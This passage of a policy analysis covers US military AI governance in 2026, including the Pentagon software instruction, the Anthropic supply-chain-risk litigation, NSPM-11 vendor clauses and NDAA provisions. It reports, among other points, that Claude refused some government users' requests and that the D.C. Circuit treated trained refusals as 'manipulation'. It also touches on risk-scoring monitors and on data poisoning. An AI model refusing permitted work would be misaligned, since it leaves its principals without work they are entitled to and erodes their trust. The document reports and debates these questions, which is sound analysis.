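| Responsible AI strategy, June 2022 | A work plan for Pentagon offices | Standing, with 29 of 64 efforts unfinished in April |
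| Responsible AI Toolkit, November 2023 | Advisory | No announced cancellation |
| Data, analytics and AI adoption strategy, 2023 | A strategy | Largely superseded by the January memorandum, though the Air Force still cites it |
| Generative AI guidance | Advisory, except for limits on data | Partly overtaken by GenAI.mil and the 2026 software instruction |
| Instruction on AI in public affairs, July 2025 | Binding | No announced cancellation |
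| Hegseth's memorandum, January 2026 | Binding orders from the secretary | In force |
| Software instruction, September 2026 | Binding, with exceptions on request | In force |

The old and new policies overlap. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, for example, cites both Hegseth's strategy and the 2023 one as its authority. Congress has also given the Pentagon a reason to keep some form of ethics policy by ordering a framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027, that must cover "compliance with ethical principles."

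### The software instruction

The Department of War's September instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), contains the clearest new controls. It requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and it applies to national security systems as well as ordinary ones.

Suppose a programme office asks an AI model to write two changes to a drone's software. One rearranges a menu on the operator's screen, and the other alters what the drone does when it loses its radio link. Both changes must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and be checked for vulnerabilities, logical errors and "subtle bugs". A human must also approve the second change because it affects safety, but the instruction does not expressly require a human to review the menu change.

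The office's record of the models it used must also list their versions and any significant datasets. Staff may not put non-public code into an outside chatbot, and an approved tool's vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not use government data to train models for anyone else. The tool must also meet the security requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). This makes the guide binding for this purpose, and the Pentagon could make its responsible-AI toolkit binding in the same way.

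One paragraph may apply to much more than AI-written code. It requires offices to identify the risks of the particular use of "each AI-enabled capability", set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment, monitor them continuously afterwards, and watch for unintended bias. Read literally, it would cover a targeting aid or an intelligence tool. But it is in a section on AI in software development, and the glossary does not define "AI-enabled capability", so an office could argue that the duty is narrower.

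The instruction does not cite the 2020 principles, but it includes much of their substance, such as human accountability, reducing bias, keeping good records and testing for a defined use. It is weakest on the "governable" principle. It requires software to have ways to recover from failures and roll back changes, but its AI section does not require an off switch.

The instruction exempts research and prototypes until they move into purchase or operational use, which could leave out a good deal of experimental AI. Offices can also request an exception, and the instruction does not list the grounds for granting one. The Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the instruction's requirements too. The Pentagon also has a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, though Hegseth has cut the staff of the office in charge of such tests.

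### Who will make policy on autonomy

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could eventually change who writes these rules. He said a four-star officer would lead it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It would have "service-like authorities" (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*), and each military service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

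The president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Until the command begins operating, a small office for unmanned systems under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, will recommend investments, shape the services' priorities and design a faster way to buy drones. National Law Review expects the office to be the main point of influence on autonomy policy for the next few years. The tasks it lists for the office do not include revising Directive 3000.09 or the ethical principles. The office could still greatly affect how strictly the services apply them, because it will advise on funding and testing priorities.

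### The intelligence community's principles

Intelligence agencies have their own six AI principles, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in July 2020 with a longer ethics framework. The principles commit agencies to respect the law, be transparent and accountable, keep AI objective and equitable, design it around people, make it secure and resilient, and draw on scientific expertise. The framework guides staff on which questions to ask and sets no penalties. OMB still referred agencies to the principles in April 2025. Trump's repeal of NSM-25 "and associated guidance" probably did not affect the principles, since they are four years older than that memorandum, but their current status is uncertain. The Pentagon's software instruction does not change the Director of National Intelligence's policies on protecting intelligence systems.

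### The case for speed, and the objection

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". Commercial models improve so quickly that troops with last year's model may be at a serious disadvantage. In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the Pentagon historically used too little AI.

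On this view, a review that keeps a useful tool from soldiers can lead to deaths too, even if nobody counts them. Hegseth also thinks small teams learn faster by giving operators AI and collecting feedback within days than by planning centrally. This seems right for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as drafting routine documents.

It is much less convincing for rare and serious failures. If a model makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 200 uses has about an 82% chance of missing it. In that case, users would accurately report that the model worked well. Replacing the model within 30 days of each new release makes this worse, because results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

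Critics also reject the idea that the Pentagon has to choose between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* supports faster military adoption but calls that choice a "false dichotomy". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. Some delays have nothing to do with safety, though, and Hegseth's complaints about slow security sign-offs and hoarded data could be addressed without cutting tests.

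In February 2026, MeriTalk reported that military officials said they were struggling to balance speed and safety under the new mandate. Hegseth's measures are likely to tilt that balance toward speed. He ordered the CDAO to track how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much staff use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but he did not order a measure of errors. He said that usage and mission impact would mainly decide future funding. Under these measures, a manager who spends three more months on testing will look slow in the monthly report, and a manager who fields a model with a hidden fault will look successful until the fault does damage.

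## Can contract terms do the work of regulation?

Hegseth's January memorandum ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A vendor that signs such a contract gives up the right to set limits on the use of its model that are narrower than the law's. The Pentagon had been demanding these terms from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic refused. The dispute that followed is the best available test of whether a vendor's contract can hold the military to a limit that the law does not impose.

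### Conditions on the seller and on the buyer

In an AI contract, the buyer can set conditions on the vendor. For example, the Pentagon's software instruction and OMB's civilian purchasing memorandum both limit training with government data. The vendor can also limit how the buyer uses the product, usually through a usage policy that lists things customers agree not to do.

A usage policy is only one way a vendor can limit its customers. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, so it may refuse a request. Monitoring software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The third layer is the usage policy, which is a promise by the customer.

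Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much weaker technical safeguards. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Suppose an analyst breaches the policy by asking Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans from bulk records. The model might refuse because of its training. If it complied, Anthropic would see neither the request nor the answer, and would find out only if somebody told the company. Anthropic could then complain or go to court, but it could not switch the model off.

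### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which news reports usually call fully autonomous weapons.

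The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

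Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

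Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

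Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

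That went well beyond declining to buy Claude. A firm that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either Claude or its Army business. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. The memorandum called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

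### One designation under two laws

A supply chain risk is usually the danger that someone has tampered with a product before it reaches the buyer. In 2010, Congress gave the Pentagon power to exclude risky suppliers because lawmakers worried about attacks through a globalised technology industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

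Hegseth relied on that law, section 3252 of Title 10, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The two laws have similar wording, but their differences decided the litigation. Congress sent challenges to FASCSA exclusions directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
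| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation blocked by a permanent injunction | Exclusion in force; request for rehearing pending |

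In the California case, the government changed its account of the danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Replacing a model means delivering a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

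Lin did not believe this was the real reason. She noted that Hegseth had announced the designation before his staff wrote the justification, that the memorandum contained repeated complaints about Anthropic's statements to the press, and that the record did not show what milder measures the department had considered. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand and misapplied section 3252. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

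The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

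The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces an extract in which Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had awarded it a contract anyway. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term.

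This is a reasonable reading of the timeline. But the wording of the February announcements and Michael's complaints about the press are direct evidence for the other explanation, and the majority gave them little weight. Both explanations could be true, since a refusal may have started the conflict and public criticism may have made the punishment harsher.

The evidence about Claude's reliability is thinner than the majority's summary suggests. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusals the government cited in the California case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov.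 Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found that the operational dispute came from one executive's question to a contractor, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was involved.

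The D.C. Circuit's reading of the word "manipulate" will probably matter more than its view of the facts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

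The majority's approach has some merit, since a model that refuses an order in combat is dangerous whether or not its maker meant any harm. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. On this reading, a defence secretary could treat almost any developer as a supply chain risk if he also found that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now also qualify as a supply chain risk.

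### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

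The split result means only part of the original ban applies. Suppose a firm builds radar displays for the Navy. Its engineers use Claude to write the software, and its marketing staff use it to write advertisements. Under Hegseth's February announcement, the firm would have had to drop Claude entirely, but the California injunction blocks that. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under the FASCSA order, the engineers must stop if a contracting officer has told the firm in writing to exclude Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that whether the order reaches business functions outside the government work depends on the case.

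Neither side has moved much. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of commentary on the interview. That list is much wider than the two prohibitions in the court record, though he may have been describing the commercial terms or an earlier stage of the talks.

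### What the other vendors accepted

Much less is public about the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Because his January order covered every contract for AI services, companies that have signed or renewed contracts since then, including the eight that reached agreements for classified networks in May, have presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form, though officials may have agreed to exceptions or extra safeguards with some of them.

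OpenAI is the most likely example. It announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Northern District of California describes a leaked memorandum in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". His description implies that OpenAI had negotiated some protection, though as a rival he had an obvious interest in belittling it. Lin's account of the facts gives no similar detail about Google or xAI, so it is unclear from it whether they asked for limits and were refused, or never asked.

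A contract clause that allows any lawful use still bars illegal uses, but in practice the government decides what is legal, at least until a court or Congress intervenes. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. A vendor that agreed to any lawful use would have little ground to object if the Pentagon rewrote the directive or waived its senior reviews, unless the contract also named the directive.

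### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the break with Anthropic. The memorandum directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Because the rule concerns a vendor's "capability" to interfere, a promise not to interfere would not be enough if the vendor could still cut the connection. A model that ran only on the vendor's own servers would therefore be hard to reconcile with the rule. The obvious solution is to put a copy on systems that the government controls, but a commercial cloud provider that runs those systems could still shut them down. Agencies will need to decide how literally to apply the rule to such companies.

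Based on Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met most of this requirement, because Anthropic could not access a deployed model and the Pentagon had to test and approve any replacement. The rule is sensible, but it protects against a danger that the Anthropic case did not really involve.

The rule applies less clearly to refusals that a vendor trains into a model before delivery. If the Pentagon tested the model and accepted it knowing about the refusals, it has arguably approved them. But testers cannot try every request, and a refusal that first appears during an operation could look much like a vendor preventing use. The rule also has a safety drawback. If a vendor discovered that its model was giving dangerously wrong answers about a certain type of aircraft, it could warn the government but could not correct or withdraw a deployed copy by itself.

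Trump backed these policies with a penalty. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's four pillars. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Officials can terminate for default, when the vendor has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

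The Council on Foreign Relations described the penalty as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and most observers saw it as a response to Anthropic. The actual wording is broader and vaguer. It covers conduct that conflicts with any of the pillars, so an agency might apply it to a vendor whose model it considered ideologically biased. The White House did not define what counts as a pattern or give the company a hearing. The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the memorandum. That demand comes from Hegseth and binds only the Pentagon, so an agency such as the CIA could perhaps still accept a vendor's limits if it judged them compatible with the pillars.

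Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. They must personally report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers but need not report them to Congress. The waivers could help agencies that want one product from a company they otherwise avoid. In April, weeks after the Pentagon's designation, news reports cited by Lin said the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

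The demand for rapid purchases from several vendors may prove the stronger tool. In his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment, Vinh Nguyen describes contracts, partnerships and competition as the government's means of gaining leverage over the firms that build frontier models. If four suppliers offer similar models, the Pentagon loses little by dropping a fifth supplier. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. His question is fair if the dropped company has the best model for a particular job.

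### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the law, and commanders answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A vendor with other values might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, and people who like the two limits that Anthropic chose might object to that one.

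Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and that Lin gave this too little weight.

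Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its own product fails. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Manufacturers in other industries decline to sell products for uses they consider unsafe, and a customer who disagrees can buy from another supplier. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

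The arguments for the two prohibitions are not equally strong. The weapons prohibition rests mainly on the claim that the models are not reliable enough, which the Pentagon can test for itself, and the prohibition should expire if they become so. The surveillance prohibition rests partly on the view that the law is out of date. That may be correct, but Congress should decide whether to change the law. A company can decline to take part in the meantime, but it has no special authority to settle the question for everyone.

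Most of this disagreement disappears if the Pentagon decides only whether to buy a restricted model and Anthropic decides only whether to sell an unrestricted one. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both accepted that the department did not have to keep Anthropic as a supplier. They disagreed over whether it could also order its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. The government's democratic argument is a strong reason to choose another vendor but a much weaker reason to penalise the one that refused. If penalties are lawful, a vendor's right to refuse is mostly useful to companies that can afford to lose their defence customers and perhaps their customers' customers.

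That threat also discourages other companies from asking for limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could let the government use FASCSA against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

### What contracts cannot do

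A contract clause covers only one vendor's product, so Anthropic's prohibitions never stopped the Pentagon from using a competitor's model for surveillance or in an autonomous weapon. When several vendors compete, the least restrictive one tends to set the limit for all of them. Limits can also disappear from an existing relationship. Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in place for about two years when the department, under a new defence secretary, demanded their removal.

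Contract terms are also harder to enforce than regulation. A regulator can usually demand records or send inspectors, but a vendor whose model runs on a classified network depends on its customer's honesty and may not know when a breach occurs. The only reported dispute about Claude's use in an operation began with an executive's question to another contractor.

Contracts are also often secret. Lawyers can study the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic because the two sides went to court and their emails became evidence. Without the lawsuits, the public would know little more than what officials and executives chose to tell reporters, as is largely true of the other vendors. If a model wrongly flagged someone for surveillance, that person would probably never see the contract. They normally could not sue over a breach either, because the government and the company made their promises only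 to each other.

The government's contract conditions apply more widely than the vendors' do. The government can extend clauses to subcontractors, as the FASCSA order does, and require testing before delivery. But these conditions cover only the product the government buys, so a company could deliver a carefully tested model to the Pentagon and release a riskier one to the public without breaching its contract.

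Contract terms do not bind companies that sell nothing to the government, such as start-ups with only consumer customers and, in most cases, foreign laboratories. Open-source models, which NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adopt, are another gap. No vendor can switch off a free model that an agency has downloaded, but the agency may also have nobody obliged to warn it about defects.

For these reasons, Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into defence and intelligence legislation. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever vendor it used, and a defence secretary could not bargain it away when negotiating a contract.

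## What has Congress written into law?

Congress has so far enacted few limits of the kind that Nguyen wants. It legislates on military AI a few sections at a time in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA is one of the few bills Congress passes every year, so members use it to carry measures that might stall on their own. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. Many of those provisions promote adoption.

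Congress has used the NDAA to impose hard limits when the danger came from a foreign supplier. The 2019 act effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, such as Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek. Congress has been more cautious about limiting the Pentagon's own use of AI, and has mostly asked the department to report what it is doing.

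One way to judge each provision is to ask whether it would still bind the Pentagon if Hegseth cancelled Directive 3000.09. He could do that with only a signature, because no statute requires the Pentagon to keep the directive.

| Provision | What it requires | Main dates | If Hegseth cancelled the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 act, section 251 | A briefing to Congress on any change to the directive | Within 30 days of the change | Probably one last briefing |
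| 2025 act, section 1066 | Annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons | Until 31 December 2029 | Little left to report |
| 2025 act, section 1638 | Nothing; it states a policy on AI and nuclear weapons | None | Unaffected |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice to Congress of waivers under the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver | No waivers left to report |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | Security rules for AI contractors | Status update by 16 June 2026 | Unaffected |
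| 2026 act, section 1533 | A common method for assessing AI models | Method by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 | Unaffected |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | A senior committee on advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | Unaffected |

### Reports about the directive

The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain its reasons. The committees can therefore learn of a change after it has taken effect. The requirement is still useful while the status of the update President Trump ordered is uncertain. If the Pentagon had issued a new version in September without announcing it, it should have briefed the committees by October.

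The 2025 act added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under the directive, including any weapon that received a waiver of the senior reviews. These reports should contain much of what outsiders don't know about how often officials use the approval process. But they go to the committees, and Congress required them only through 2029.

Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days each time it waives the directive. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

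Suppose the deputy defence secretary lets the Army field a target-hunting munition on 1 March 2027 without the senior reviews, for an expected six months. The committees would hear about it by 31 March. If the Army were still using the munition a year later, section 1061 would not require a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues point out that an old waiver might not appear in later annual reports either. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected term, and regular updates on waivers that have no end date, which would take little effort.

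All three duties fail the cancellation test, because they require the Pentagon to report to Congress on a policy it is free to abolish. Cancelling the directive would presumably count as a change and trigger a final briefing. After that, the Pentagon would have no waivers or approvals under the directive to report, though it might still have to report deployments.

The nuclear provision in the 2025 act does not depend on any Pentagon document, but it states a policy without setting a prohibition or a procedure. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Since Trump repealed the 2024 framework's ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, this provision is the closest thing to a rule on the subject in these acts.

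### Security rules for contractors

Section 1513 of the 2026 act is the closest Congress has come to regulating the companies that supply military AI. It requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academics to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems. The framework must cover threats such as disloyal insiders, tampering by adversaries, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

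The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that the standards apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. A company that ignored the framework could then lose its contract. But Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing down AI. Hegseth put speed first in his January memorandum, a few weeks after Congress passed the act, so officials may well settle for light requirements.

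The section is unrelated to the directive and would remain in force if the directive were canceled. It protects models only from theft and sabotage, so a contractor could meet every standard and still deliver an inaccurate model, such as one that mistakes buses for missile launchers.

### A common method for assessing models

Section 1533 deals more directly with whether military AI works. Congress told the Pentagon to form a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models before purchase, set up a process for approving individual uses, and decide how closely to assess a model based on the risk of its final use.

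Congress did not set a performance threshold. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a threshold written into statute could quickly become outdated and be difficult to change. They are more critical of Congress for leaving "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined.

The Pentagon must use the method to assess its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The definition excludes systems that the Pentagon uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations.

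The threshold is a poor measure of danger. It would easily cover the writing assistant on GenAI.mil but exclude a targeting aid that 40 planners at a combatant command use every day, even if the aid's recommendations led to air strikes. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the excluded systems may be the most powerful ones and the hardest to monitor. Elsewhere in the section, Congress refers more broadly to the models the department uses, so the team could apply its method to small systems too, but it has no deadline for doing so.

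Lowering the user threshold would not solve this, because it would bring in many trivial tools. Congress could add any system that supports a decision to use force, however few people use it. The research exclusion is easier to defend, since an early prototype hurts nobody, but it does not specify when a long field experiment becomes operational use.

The timetable is also slow. The assessment method is due 18 months after Congress passed the act, while Hegseth wants users to have new models within 30 days of release. A model released in January 2026 could reach the troops and be followed by several newer ones before the Pentagon had a standard way to assess any of them. The same office is responsible for both deploying models quickly and assessing them.

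### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 is the first of the NDAA provisions described here to address artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. It created a steering committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The members are mostly senior deputies from the military services and the Pentagon offices responsible for technology.

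By 31 January 2027, the committee must send Congress a report that includes:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach AGI;
- a forecast of the technologies that could lead there, such as AI agents and new kinds of chip;
- an analysis of what such systems would do to military operations, training and budgets;
- a strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making" and prevent misuse;
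- an assessment of adversaries' pursuit of AGI, with options for countering it.

This is an ambitious list for a body that is required to meet only once every three months. If the committee began work on its deadline of 1 April 2026, it might meet three or four times before the report was due. Congress gave it no budget or staff of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee's busy senior members will delegate the work to junior officials, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and postpones the hard disagreements.

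The committee could still matter because its chairs, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, have more power over autonomous weapons than almost anyone else in the department. The deputy secretary grants waivers, and the vice chairman sits on both senior reviews. The committee will also exist until 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due, which would leave time to turn its recommendations into orders. The duty to report passes the cancellation test, but it only requires the committee to think about limits. Congress set no further tasks for the remaining months, and nothing obliges Hegseth to adopt the committee's policy.

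### Which deadlines has the Pentagon met?

Five deadlines in the 2026 act had passed by December 2026. The Pentagon had to set up the steering committee and a task force on "sandboxes" (isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools safely) by 1 April. It had to form the model-assessment team by 1 June, send Congress an update on the contractor security rules by 16 June, and brief Congress on the sandboxes by 1 August.

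Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence, as of 30 June, that the steering committee existed. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the date, because Congress did not require an announcement. The status of the other four is also unclear to the public, because the updates and briefings go to the defence committees. Congress required a briefing on the model-assessment team within 30 days of each major milestone, so committee members should know whether the team exists.

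In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the steering committee. He had good reason to ask early, because the Pentagon's responsible-AI council had gone a long time without meeting.

The next two deadlines are 1 January 2027, when the Pentagon must name officials to lead model assessment in specialised fields, and 31 January, when the steering committee's report is due. Basumallik and colleagues mention no penalty for missing these deadlines. By contrast, one section of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the draft NDAA for fiscal 2027, would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until the committees receive a briefing about a laboratory project. Another section would repeal dozens of older reporting requirements from acts going back to 2016, which shows how easily such requirements can be removed.

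### The bills that senators wrote in June 2026

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made the directive a political issue, and several Democrats proposed bills to limit military AI. The bills differ most in how much AI they cover.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, is the broadest of the bills described here. It would require the Pentagon to treat certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", including autonomous weapons, software that recommends targets, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks, the selection of nuclear targets, and certain analysis of individuals inside the United States. An official at or above the rank of under secretary would have to approve each application in writing before operational use. The official would first have to ensure that the department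 had completed realistic tests and a legal review, recorded known failures and limits, and set up fallback procedures and logs that investigators could examine later.

The Pentagon would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment.

Gillibrand's list would fill two large gaps in Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber capabilities and does not require senior review of software that only recommends targets. It would also give senior officials more to review. Requiring one signature per application is more practical than the three now required for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has hundreds of AI uses, and an under secretary who has to sign too many approvals is likely to stop reading them.

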